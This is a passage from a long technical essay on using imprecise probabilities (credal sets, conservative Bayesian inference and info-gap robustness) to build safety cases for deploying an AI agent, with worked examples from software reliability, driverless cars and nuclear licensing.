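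The disagreement disappears if the company is willing to choose between deploying and retraining by tossing a coin. That gamble has an expected payoff of 50 under every distribution, and all three rules reject human approval when it is available. Walley proved that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when such mixtures are available and the credal set includes its boundary. But a regulator is unlikely to approve a release decided by a coin toss, so the choice of rule still matters.

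The rules also differ in how often they leave the decision open. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) considers six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Gamma-maximin leaves one bet, E-admissibility three and maximality four. Gamma-maximin selects a guaranteed payment, which is not the best bet under any single probability of heads.

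Gamma-maximin resembles how many people choose. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both preferences, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the reverse. Gamma-maximin fits both, because the lower probabilities are 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". The fact that many people choose this way does not show that the rule is right. Some economists think people make these choices because they suspect that whoever offers the bet has an advantage, and a regulator might similarly suspect a developer who chose the tests.

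Gamma-maximin seems the best fit for a safety case because the burden of proof is on the developer. Applied to a threshold, the same principle requires the upper probability of failure to be below the limit. The agent fails this test because its upper probability is 1.95 in 10,000. The drawback of the rule is that one extreme distribution can decide the result, so people will argue about which distributions belong in the set.

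### When learning widens the range

New evidence can make a range wider, an effect that statisticians call dilation. Suppose the company is exactly 90% confident that the agent is safe. It then asks for a verdict from an automatic grader that is right with probability *x*, whether or not the agent is safe. The company knows only that *x* is between 40% and 95%. If the grader passes the agent, the probability that the agent is safe becomes

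0.9*x* / (0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*))

which is anywhere from 86% to 99.4%. If the grader fails the agent, the range is 32% to 93%. Either verdict replaces an exact figure with a range that includes it.

In the extreme case, the starting probability is ½ and the grader's accuracy could be anything. Either verdict then widens the probability from exactly ½ to the whole range from 0 to 1. The philosopher Roger White posed a puzzle with this structure, about a painted coin, and objected that people who know in advance what their opinion will be should already hold it.

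The usual reply is that the verdict does matter, but the company does not know in which direction. If the grader is 95% accurate, a pass is good news, and if it is 40% accurate, a pass is bad news. Each distribution in the set is updated sensibly, and the results differ because the distributions started with different assumptions about the grader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the range for one event is an incomplete summary of a credal set, so two verdicts can produce the same range and still leave the company with different beliefs.

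Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule or a restriction on the permitted sets could avoid dilation. In the grader's case, a mild restriction removes most of the problem. If the company can show that the grader is no worse than a coin toss, a pass can only raise the figure, to somewhere between 90% and 99.4%, and a fail can only lower it. This is a good reason to validate a grader before relying on its verdicts.

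Dilation causes a more serious problem for gamma-maximin. Suppose deployment gains $1 million if the agent is safe and loses $4 million if it is not. Without the grader, the expected gain is $500,000. After seeing the verdict, a company that follows gamma-maximin will deploy on a pass and hold back on a fail. If the grader is only 40% accurate, the expected gain from doing that is $120,000. Beforehand, the company would therefore pay up to $380,000 not to see the verdict. Of the rule's drawbacks, this is the main one Elga mentions in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A safety rule should not give developers a reason to avoid tests. The company could avoid the problem by committing in advance to ignore the verdict, but it would have to keep that commitment even after the grader had failed the agent.

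### Elga's two bets

Elga argued in 2010 that no reasonable decision rule exists for people with imprecise probabilities. Suppose someone offers a person two bets on whether it will rain, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. The person knows in advance that both offers are coming, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about the weather between the two offers.

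Suppose the person's probability of rain ranges from 10% to 80%. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B has one between −$7.50 and $10. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, the person may accept or reject each bet, and so may reject both. But rejecting both is worse than accepting both whether or not it rains, and Elga considers it plainly irrational.

Elga rejects two obvious repairs. The person could bet as if the probability were 45%, the midpoint of the range, but they would then be acting on a single unsupported number again, and the range would have no purpose. A rule could instead require anyone who has rejected bet A to accept bet B. But bet B has the same possible payoffs for that person as for someone who was never offered bet A, and Elga sees no reason to impose different requirements on two people with the same beliefs and the same choice.

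In the errata, Elga concedes that gamma-maximin escapes the argument if the person looks ahead. Someone who has accepted bet A will also accept bet B, because that turns a possible loss into a certain $5. Someone who has rejected bet A will reject bet B and get nothing. A person who foresees this accepts bet A, because $5 is better than nothing. Chandler showed that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, and argued that Elga had given no reason to demand the stronger one. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets.

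Elga's argument does show that permissive rules can waste money when people apply them to one decision at a time. A company could make the same mistake if separate review boards turned down two projects whose risks cancelled out, and it could avoid the mistake by reviewing the projects together. This problem hardly arises in a safety case, which usually supports one deployment. The argument is therefore a stronger objection to imprecise probability as a general theory of rational belief than to its use in safety cases.

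### Sets too wide to learn

If a credal set contains every possible prior, updating on evidence does not narrow its range of probabilities. Philosophers call this belief inertia. In the example of the good and poor agents, suppose the company allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the agent is poor. A prior of exactly 1 stays at 1 after any number of clean tests. However many tests the company runs, priors close enough to 1 also remain high, and the updated probabilities still cover the whole range from 0 to 1.

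Walley accepted the result. He thought that complete ignorance was a trivial state from which people should not expect to conclude much, but that sets nearly as wide can still give reasonable answers. The example supports this view. If the company caps the probability of a poor agent at 99%, about 24,000 tests without a failure bring the expected failure rate below the limit for every distribution in the set. With a cap of 99.99%, it takes about 42,000.

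That reply leaves the cap to be justified. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes a dilemma for people who adopted credal sets so that their beliefs would reflect only their evidence. If they admit every prior, they cannot learn, and if they exclude some, they seem to go beyond the evidence. Another proposal is to discard priors that gave the observed evidence a very low probability, but somebody would have to choose the cut-off.

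The dilemma is more damaging to a philosophical theory than to a safety case, where the company can state its cap and defend it, as it might by citing its record with similar agents. Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of work on software reliability, takes this approach. It considers every prior that fits a few stated beliefs and gives the least favourable result.

### Infra-Bayesianism

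Infra-Bayesianism, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel started in 2020, uses credal sets to build a mathematical theory of learning agents. Theories of learning agents often assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its environment exactly. That is implausible for an agent much smaller than its environment, especially if the environment contains other agents. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe only part of the environment. It might specify how a database responds to commands and leave open what the database's users will do.

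A policy is a rule that fixes the agent's action after every possible history. In the simplest version of the theory, a hypothesis assigns each policy a credal set over the histories that could follow. The best policy under a hypothesis is the one with the lowest worst-case expected loss. This is gamma-maximin with losses in place of payoffs, applied to whole policies instead of single choices. Suppose one possible environment answers a command correctly 1 time in 12 and another always does. Under a hypothesis that allows both, and every mixture of them, the agent must plan as if answers will be correct 1 time in 12 if wrong answers increase the loss.

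The theory measures learning by regret, the gap between a policy's worst-case expected loss and the lowest any policy could achieve under the same hypothesis. A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies brings regret towards zero under every hypothesis in the class as the agent's time horizon grows. Researchers have proved that optimal policies exist for a prior over such hypotheses, and that these policies will learn any learnable countable class if the prior gives every hypothesis in it some weight.

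The agent puts ordinary probabilities on the hypotheses but reasons about the worst case within each one. This makes sense because one hypothesis may well be correct about what it describes, even if none describes the environment completely. The agent can learn which one that is, and needs worst-case reasoning only for what that hypothesis leaves out.

Infra-Bayesianism is a long way from supporting a safety case. Its theorems concern idealised agents that find the optimal policy. To use them, the company would need a class of hypotheses that covers its production systems, a loss function for outages, and proof that its trained agent comes close to the optimal policy. The proof is probably the hardest to get, because nobody derived the agent's behaviour from the theory.

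### Credal deep learning

Researchers have tested credal methods in machine learning experiments. An ordinary classifier assigns one probability to each possible answer and is often very confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. A credal classifier gives a set of distributions over the answers, which should widen when an input is unfamiliar.

In *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning*, Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) choose several priors for a network's parameters and several network designs. They suggest that two to five of each are usually enough. For each combination of prior and design, they train a Bayesian neural network, which has a distribution over its parameters instead of fixed values. Given a new input, each network produces a distribution over the answers, and the credal set consists of these distributions and all their mixtures.

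The set provides separate measures of chance (aleatoric uncertainty) and ignorance (epistemic uncertainty). Both are based on entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. The researchers use the lowest entropy in the set as the aleatoric uncertainty, and the gap between the lowest and the highest as the epistemic uncertainty. The method also returns the smallest group of answers whose combined probability meets a required level under every member of the set. Suppose a network must label a command as safe, unclear or destructive. One member gives these labels probabilities of 92%, 5% and 3%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. At a required level of 90%, the method would return "safe or unclear", whose lowest probability across the set is 95%.

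This guarantee holds relative to the credal set. If all nine networks learned from data with the same gap, the right answer could fall outside the group much more often than the stated level suggests. The researchers tested the method on predicting vehicle motion for autonomous driving and on modelling blood glucose for an artificial pancreas, and it performed better than an ordinary ensemble of Bayesian networks in both. Its drawback is the computation it requires, since it uses one network for each combination of prior and design.

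*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) compared four methods based on credal sets and similar ideas with a standard network, two Bayesian methods and two kinds of ensemble. The comparison used CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten categories. The four methods were better and more consistent at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones. They also combined high accuracy with low calibration error, meaning that their confidence closely matched the share of their answers that were right. A standard network and one of the newer networks both misclassified two misleading photographs, but the standard network was 87% and 95% confident in its answers, while the newer one was 4% and 33% confident. The paper was written by developers of these methods to argue for them, but the results suggest that the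 methods are better at detecting their own ignorance.

These experiments are closer to practice than infra-Bayesianism but still fall well short of a safety case. They measure performance on image benchmarks and a few control problems, whereas the company needs a bound on how often a language-model agent causes outages. Training many Bayesian versions of a frontier model would also be extremely expensive. The most promising use is probably a smaller credal network that flags unfamiliar tasks and sends them to a person. In the earlier Bayesian network, destructive commands caused 2.7 outages per 10,000 tasks, most of them on unfamiliar tasks. The detector would have to catch about 70% of unfamiliar tasks to bring that rate within the limit. The company would have to measure the detector's success on its own live tasks, because a CIFAR-10 score doesn't show how well the detector would do on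 them.

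## Conservative Bayesian inference in safety assurance

Conservative Bayesian inference is the most developed engineering use of credal sets. It considers all the priors that fit a few beliefs stated by the assessor and reports the least favourable result. The assessor may state only one belief, such as 90% confidence that a failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000.

The licensing of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s partly motivated this work, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). Experts could not agree that the reactor's protection software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands. The regulators eventually accepted 1 in 1,000, after a review found the plant would be safe enough at that failure rate. Some of the reasoning seems to have been that anyone fairly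 confident of the stronger claim could treat the weaker one as certain. The researchers wanted to know whether such reasoning is ever justified.

### The starting bound

Suppose an assessor has confidence pL that the failure rate is at most qL, and is certain that it is at most qH. The expected failure rate is highest if all the probability lies as far up as these beliefs allow, with pL exactly at qL and the rest at qH. Whatever the assessor's full prior might be, the expected rate therefore cannot exceed

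pL·qL + (1 − pL)·qH

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, apply this to a claim of one failure in a billion demands. If the assessor is 99% confident in the claim, and the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the bound is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The bound is about 1 in 100,000, or 10,000 times the claimed rate. Almost all of it comes from the second term, so strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it. Raising confidence in the claim from 99% to 99.9% would cut the bound tenfold.

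The Sizewell reasoning is weak by this standard. If qH is 1, an assessor needs 99.91% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 before they can safely use 1 in 1,000 in the rest of the safety case. Fallback claims help a little. An assessor who is 90% confident in a rate of 1 in 100,000, and makes no other claim, starts with a bound of about 0.1. Adding 99% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 lowers the bound to about 0.01. A demanding claim still needs evidence from operation or testing.

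### How clean tests lower the bound

A clean record makes high failure rates less believable, so the least favourable prior changes as the record grows. Before testing, the worst possibility is an agent that fails on every task, and a single success rules that out. An agent that fails on 1 task in 1,000 would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of completing 10,000 tasks without a failure. If the assessor kept using either of these failure rates as the alternative to qL, that rate would lose nearly all its weight, and the bound would fall almost to qL too soon.

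The alternative that does most to raise the bound is bad enough to matter but good enough to have plausibly survived the tests. Bishop and colleagues proved that the least favourable prior still has just two points. One stays at qL, with probability pL, and the other moves to whatever rate *z* gives the highest value of

[pL·qL(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL)·*z*(1 − *z*)ⁿ] / [pL(1 − qL)ⁿ + (1 − pL)(1 − *z*)ⁿ]

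after *n* clean tests. For long test runs and low failure rates, the result is close to qL + *v*/*n*, where *v* depends only on the assessor's initial confidence and satisfies *v*·e^(*v* + 1) = (1 − pL)/pL.

The company in the running example tolerates at most one serious failure in 10,000 tasks. Suppose it sets qL at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit, and qH at 1 because it cannot rule out any failure rate above qL.

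| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 (pL) | Bound before testing | Bound after 10,000 clean tasks | Clean tasks needed to meet the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.14 in 10,000 | about 440 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.38 in 10,000 | about 3,100 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 in 10,000 | about 12,200 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | no number is enough |

With 90% initial confidence, the bound falls to about 1.4 in 100,000 and the agent passes easily. After testing, the other point of the least favourable prior has moved from a probability of 1 to 1.14 in 10,000, and its weight has dropped from 10% to about 4%. With 10% initial confidence, the agent narrowly fails. With no initial confidence, the company learns nothing from testing, which is the belief inertia described earlier.

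After 10,000 clean tasks, the agent meets the limit if pL is above about 14%. The method's main practical attraction, it seems to me, is that reviewers do not have to agree on a prior, or even on a value for pL, as long as they all put it above 14%.

That confidence has to come from evidence other than the 10,000 tests, or the company would be counting the same evidence twice. Bishop and colleagues suggest collecting data on how often safety claims in an industry have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. AI agents have no long record of this kind, so the company would probably have to rely on its experience with similar agents.

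The bound never falls below qL, however long the clean record, because the least favourable prior puts no probability on values below qL. To justify a bound below qL, an assessor needs a further belief, such as some probability that the system has no faults at all. That belief can be reasonable for a simple, formally verified device, perhaps including the agent's rate limiter, but it is hard to defend for the agent itself.

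### A different worst case for each claim

The least favourable prior also depends on what the company wants to claim. The table below uses 90% initial confidence and 10,000 clean tasks throughout.

| Claim | Rate at the second point of the worst prior | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failure rate | 1.14 in 10,000 | at most 0.14 in 10,000 |
| Confidence that the agent meets the limit | just above 1 in 10,000 | at least 95.7% |
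| Chance of no outage in the next 10,000 tasks | 0.82 in 10,000 | at least 88% |

The agent now meets a 95% confidence requirement that it failed under both default priors. A conservative method can give a better result than a standard one because it uses earlier evidence that the default priors leave out.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) warns that a prior that is worst-case for one claim can be optimistic for another. Using the wrong prior can change a decision. After only 1,000 clean tasks, the correct worst-case confidence that the agent meets the limit is about 91%. If the company used the prior that is worst-case for the expected failure rate, it would get 96% and wrongly conclude that the agent had met the 95% requirement.

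*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) presents a general theorem for an assessor who divides the possible failure rates into any number of intervals and gives each a probability. The theorem gives the lowest chance, across all priors that fit these probabilities, that the next *m* demands will all succeed. The worst prior puts each interval's probability on a single point. As the intervals become finer, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference.

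They compared this with the uniform prior, under which 4,602 clean demands give a 99% chance that the next 46 will succeed. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of failure probability, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The requirement rose to 46,861 clean demands. The tenfold difference comes entirely from how the uniform prior spreads probability within the intervals, which is the part an assessor would find hardest to justify. Salako and Muhammad call the method's conservatism "relative, not absolute", and treat it as a special case of gamma-maximin in which the only options are to accept or reject the software.

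### After a failure

Suppose the agent had caused one outage during its 10,000 tests. The company's stated beliefs allow a prior that puts the 90% probability on the agent never failing. Under that prior, one outage rules out that possibility, and the beliefs set no limit on how unreliable the agent might otherwise be. The bound therefore jumps to 1, and no number of later successes lowers it.

Salako and Muhammad defend this seemingly absurd result as correctly reflecting how little the assessor has said. The assessor can avoid it by stating and defending another belief, for example that even a good agent fails at some very low rate. A single outage is then compatible with a good agent. Few people would object to that belief for software as complex as an AI agent, although they might disagree about the rate.

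The records also need enough detail to distinguish types of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026) examine this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, using the example of a monitor that decides when a driverless car needs an intervention. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but some logs record only that it failed. The missing detail doesn't change the number of tests required if there are no failures, but after one failure it can make a supposedly conservative calculation far too optimistic.

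The agent's outages are similarly ambiguous, since it can cause one with a destructive command or by flooding a database. Suppose the company believes that even a good agent has some minimum overall failure rate, but specifies no minimum for each type of failure. These beliefs are consistent with a good agent that never floods a database. If the log records a flood as the cause of the outage, worst-case confidence falls to zero and stays there. If the log records only "outage", the calculation misses this possibility, and later successes appear to restore confidence.

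Stating a minimum rate for each type of failure makes recovery possible but slow. In one of the researchers' cases, recovery took about 1,000 times as many further successes as in the calculation without failure types. If the types are unknown, the researchers advise repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest confidence. The company could avoid much of this by recording the cause of every outage.

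### Tasks that are not independent

All these figures assume that task outcomes are independent, given the failure rate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor doubt this. Their model adds the probability that one failure will be followed by another. In the extreme case, this probability is 1 and the first outcome repeats forever. A system with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 then has a 99.9% chance of showing no failures, however long the testing lasts.

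An agent might behave roughly like this if it always worked with one database configuration and always failed with another, and a whole test run used the same configuration. Suppose the company gives 90% probability to a good agent that fails on 1 task in 100,000, and 9% to an ordinary poor one that fails just over once in 10,000. It gives the last 1% to an agent of the extreme kind, with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Its confidence in the good agent changes as follows:

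| Clean tasks | Confidence in the good agent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 95% |
| 50,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4% |

Even the good agent would have caused about ten outages in a million tasks, so a record that clean is suspicious. Salako and Zhao proved that, in their model, worst-case confidence eventually falls towards zero whenever the assessor gives any probability to positively correlated outcomes. Doubts about negative correlation had no noticeable effect.

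The fall depends on the assumption that even a good system is imperfect. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that the problem largely disappears if we assign some probability to the software being fault-free, but that probability is hard to defend for an AI agent. The company would do better to investigate why the record is so clean. The tests may be too easy, or the grader may be missing outages.

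### Driverless cars

The best-known application of conservative Bayesian inference to machine learning is in driverless cars. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers, for whom it used a rate of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) revisited this figure in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They found that 69 million miles are enough if an assessor starts with 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers, but that 476 million are needed if the assessor starts with 10% confidence.

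Such confidence might come from a simple backup system that can stop the car without machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has worked out how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people want from these cars.

By their formula, one fatality would raise the requirement with 90% initial confidence from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under a uniform prior. The formula assumes that no car can have a fatality rate below one per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres and engines sometimes fail. Raising that minimum to one per 10¹¹ miles would reduce the requirement after a fatality to about 710 million miles, although the choice of minimum hardly affects the requirement when there have been no fatalities.

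The 2020 study also considers a car that moves to a new city or receives new software after 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain that the change has not made the car less safe, the car needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs another 19 million, and if 80% confident, another 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor's strong initial belief applied only to the old city or software. AI developers often update their models, so they could also need much more evidence after a change.

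Waymo's robotaxis in several American cities had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly four times the lowest of the three original requirements, just short of RAND's figure, and a little over half of the highest. However, all three require miles without a fatality, and Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. RAND's benchmark was also a national average, whereas Waymo's figures cover five cities, and Quartz (2026) reports that its cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance.

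The evidence on more common crashes is much stronger. Waymo reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. Its figures imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 58 for human drivers. *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (TechSpot, 2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

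Waymo accumulated these miles by operating its cars, so it lacked most of this evidence when it first had to decide whether they were safe enough. For this reason, Bishop and colleagues recommend introducing new systems cautiously and in small numbers. The company with the agent could begin with live tasks on a few systems, with a person approving every change and recording which ones would have caused an outage. If it started with 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 100,000, about 440 clean live tasks would bring the bound within the company's limit, even without the test record.

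## Info-gap robustness

Info-gap theory measures only how large an error in the nominal estimate the decision can tolerate. Unlike conservative Bayesian inference, it therefore does not require the company to state a probability, such as its confidence that the agent fails on at most 1 task in 100,000. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory and named it after the gap between what people know and what they need to know to decide responsibly.

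### Why tolerance of error matters

Ben-Haim argues in *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012) that probability can never represent all uncertainty. People change their behaviour when they discover something new, and nobody can predict a discovery without already having made it. Past data therefore cannot establish how people, or anything that depends on them, will behave. A probability distribution fitted to the past may be badly wrong, especially about the rare events that a safety analyst most wants to avoid. The company with the agent has this problem because its engineers will probably find uses for the agent that its tests did not cover.

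Choosing the option with the best predicted outcome is risky when the models behind the prediction may contain large errors. Ben-Haim instead recommends satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for seeking an outcome that is good enough. The decision maker first states what the outcome must achieve, then prefers the option that can tolerate the most model error and still achieve it.

Ben-Haim advises anyone with reliable probabilities to use them instead of info-gap theory, which is "for the epistemically impoverished" (*Innovation Dilemmas, Design Optimization, and Info-Gaps*, 2016).

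### The robustness function

An info-gap analysis has three parts. The system model gives the outcome of a decision for each value of the uncertain quantity. The requirement is the worst outcome that the decision maker will accept. The uncertainty model is a family of sets U(*h*) that expand around the nominal estimate as *h* grows.

For the agent, the uncertain quantity is its failure rate *p*, which is also the outcome, and the requirement is that *p* is at most 1 in 10,000. Suppose the company takes 0.5 in 10,000 as its nominal estimate, the expected rate under the Jeffreys prior, and measures error as a fraction of it. With all rates per 10,000 tasks, the sets are

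U(*h*) = {*p* ≥ 0 : |*p* − 0.5| ≤ 0.5*h*}, for every *h* ≥ 0

When *h* is 0, the set contains only the nominal estimate. When *h* is 0.2, it contains every rate from 0.4 to 0.6. Each set includes all the smaller ones, and *h* has no upper limit, because the company does not claim to know how wrong its estimate is.

The robustness function gives the largest *h* at which every member of the set still meets the requirement. For a limit *L*, it is

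ĥ(*L*) = max {*h* : *p* ≤ *L* for every *p* in U(*h*)}

The highest rate in U(*h*) is 0.5(1 + *h*), which reaches the limit of 1 when *h* is 1. The agent's true failure rate could therefore be twice the estimate, an error of 100%, without exceeding the limit.

In simple cases like this one, robustness is the margin between the limit and the nominal estimate, divided by a unit of error. *Contaminant remediation decision analysis using information gap theory* (Harp and Vesselinov, 2018) derives a similar formula for a chemical spill above an aquifer. It takes the difference between the legal limit and the predicted concentration of the contaminant, and divides it by a measure of how strongly errors in the estimated contaminant flow would affect that prediction. Each element of its uncertainty sets is a curve of flow over time, so the analysis covers both a single surge and a long series of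 small excesses.

If the limit equals the nominal estimate, the robustness is zero. Ben-Haim calls this property zeroing, and concludes that a predicted outcome is a poor basis for choosing between designs, because the slightest unfavourable error would prevent it. Robustness falls as the limit becomes stricter. The agent can meet a limit of 2 in 10,000 despite a 300% error in the estimate, but a limit of 0.75 in 10,000 allows only a 50% error.

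Zeroing also shows how much robustness depends on the nominal estimate. If the company had used the uniform prior, its estimate would have been almost exactly 1 in 10,000, and the same test record would have given a robustness of almost zero. If it had used the raw failure rate, with no failures in 10,000 tests, its estimate would have been zero. Any percentage of zero is zero, so the robustness would have appeared unlimited. Info-gap theory puts no probabilities on the error, but the company in this example still has to choose a prior.

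### Finding the weakest assumption

The 100% figure treats the failure rate as one uncertain number. A more detailed system model can give a very different result. The company's earlier calculation, which allowed a 5% chance that the tests do not resemble the live work, put the expected number of failures per 10,000 tasks at

0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.975

The company assumed a failure rate of 10 for that case, and it can use info-gap to ask how wrong that figure could be before the total reaches the limit. That happens at 10.5, so the decision tolerates an error of only 5%. If both this figure and the 5% doubt about the tests could be wrong by the same proportion at once, the tolerance falls to about 2.5%.

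An assumption that the company more or less guessed would have to be accurate to within a few per cent. Info-gap's most useful contribution to the agent's safety case is probably to show which assumption the decision depends on, without requiring anyone to agree on a probability for it. But a company that wanted a favourable answer could report the 100% and leave out the 5%, so a reviewer should ask which quantities the analysis allowed to vary.

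### The innovation dilemma

New technology often promises better results than the technology it would replace, but people know less about how it could go wrong. Ben-Haim calls the choice between the two an innovation dilemma.

Suppose the company can run its agent on a new AI model or an older one. For each model, it has an estimated (nominal) failure rate and a unit of error, which is a rough judgement of how wrong the estimate might be. The new model has a nominal rate of 1 in 100,000 tasks. Its unit of error is 9 in 100,000, because the company has little experience with it. The older model has a nominal rate of 4 in 100,000 and a unit of error of 2 in 100,000. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence*, which applies info-gap to medical tests, stresses that the actual error may be larger than such a unit.

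The robustness of the new model is (*L* − 1)/9, and that of the older model is (*L* − 4)/2.

| Limit (failures per 100,000 tasks) | Robustness of the new model | Robustness of the older model | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.1 | 8 | older |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | older |
| about 4.9 | 0.43 | 0.43 | equal |
| 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.25 | new |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0 | new |

At the company's actual limit of 10 (1 in 10,000), the older model can tolerate three units of error and the new model only one. The company should therefore prefer the older model, even though its predicted failure rate is four times as high. If the limit were tighter than about 4.9, the new model would tolerate more error than the older one.

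Ben-Haim gives an engineering example with the same structure. A hole drilled in a metal plate concentrates stress around its edge. An unpolished hole is nominally a perfect circle, with a predicted stress concentration factor of 2.0, but it may have small blemishes that raise the stress. Polishing removes the blemishes but leaves the hole slightly out of round, with a predicted factor of 2.9. The two robustness curves cross at about 3.3, so an engineer should polish the hole only if a factor above that is acceptable.

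A stricter safety requirement favours the less familiar model because the familiar one has little or no margin left. At a limit of 4, any unfavourable error makes the older model fail, whereas the new model tolerates an error of a third of a unit. That is still a small margin, and the burden of proof is on the developer, so a company with that limit should probably deploy neither model. Robustness ranks the options, but somebody still has to decide how much robustness is enough. *Info-Gap Theory* (Ben-Haim, 2025) describes the resolution of an innovation dilemma as "never unambiguous".

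The theory also defines opportuneness, the smallest error that would make a better-than-expected outcome possible. Reaching a rate of 0.5 in 100,000 would require a favourable error of only 0.06 units for the new model and 1.75 for the older one. Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to choose between options that are about equally robust. Opportuneness seems less relevant to a safety case, where a lucky result does not compensate for an unacceptable risk.

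### Robustness and the chance of success

Ben-Haim says that the more robust model is often also more likely to meet the limit, and calls robustness a proxy for probability in those cases. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) gives theorems on when this holds.

Suppose the true failure rate of each of the two models is its nominal rate plus *e* units of error. A model then meets the limit exactly when *e* is no greater than its robustness, which is 3 for the older model and 1 for the new one. If *e* has the same probability distribution for both models, even one the company does not know, the older model is at least as likely to meet the limit, because any error the new model can tolerate is also within the older model's robustness.

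The comparison requires both units of error to have been judged equally well, which is doubtful when one of the models is unfamiliar. The people who chose 9 as the new model's unit had little experience to base it on. With a unit of 3, the new model would have been exactly as robust as the older one at the limit of 10, and with a smaller unit, more robust.

### Uncertain probabilities of failure

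Info-gap theory can be used together with probability. A probability represents chance, and info-gap analysis measures how much error in that probability a decision can tolerate. *Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty* (Ben-Haim, 2023) recommends this for reliability work, where failures usually lie in the tail of a distribution. Data on the tail are scarce, and a small error in its shape can greatly change the estimated probability of failure.

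The worked example is a disease that spreads up an estuary towards a town. The distance it has travelled after time *t* is *a*√*t*, where *a* is random and has an exponential distribution with parameter λ. If the town is 10 units from the sea and needs time *T* to prepare, the probability that the disease arrives too soon is

P(failure) = exp(−10λ/√*T*)

The best estimate of λ is 0.5, with a unit of error of 0.3. If the town needs 5 units of time to prepare, the estimated probability of failure is about 11%. If the town will accept 20%, it meets its requirement as long as λ is at least 0.36. This gives a robustness of a little under 0.5, which Ben-Haim considers low. If the town could prepare in 1 unit of time, the robustness would be about 1.1, which he considers moderate.

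The company can analyse its agent in the same way. At the nominal rate of 0.5 in 10,000, the probability of at least one outage in 1,000 tasks is about 4.9%. If the company will accept a 10% probability, the nominal rate can be wrong by up to about 111%. If it will accept only 5%, the tolerable error falls to less than 3%, which leaves almost no margin.

### Is info-gap a form of worst-case analysis?

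The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich is the most persistent critic of info-gap theory. In *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (2007), he disputes Ben-Haim's claim that the theory is "radically different" from earlier ones and proves that its robustness model is an instance of Wald's maximin rule, which chooses the option with the best worst case.

The proof describes a game in which the decision maker chooses an option and a value of *h*, and then an opponent chooses the worst failure rate in U(*h*). The decision maker receives *h* if that rate meets the limit and nothing if it does not. If the company chooses the older model and sets *h* at 3, the worst rate is exactly 10 and the company receives 3. If it sets *h* at 3.1, the worst rate is 10.2 and the company receives nothing. The most the company can guarantee with the older model is 3, which is that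 model's robustness.

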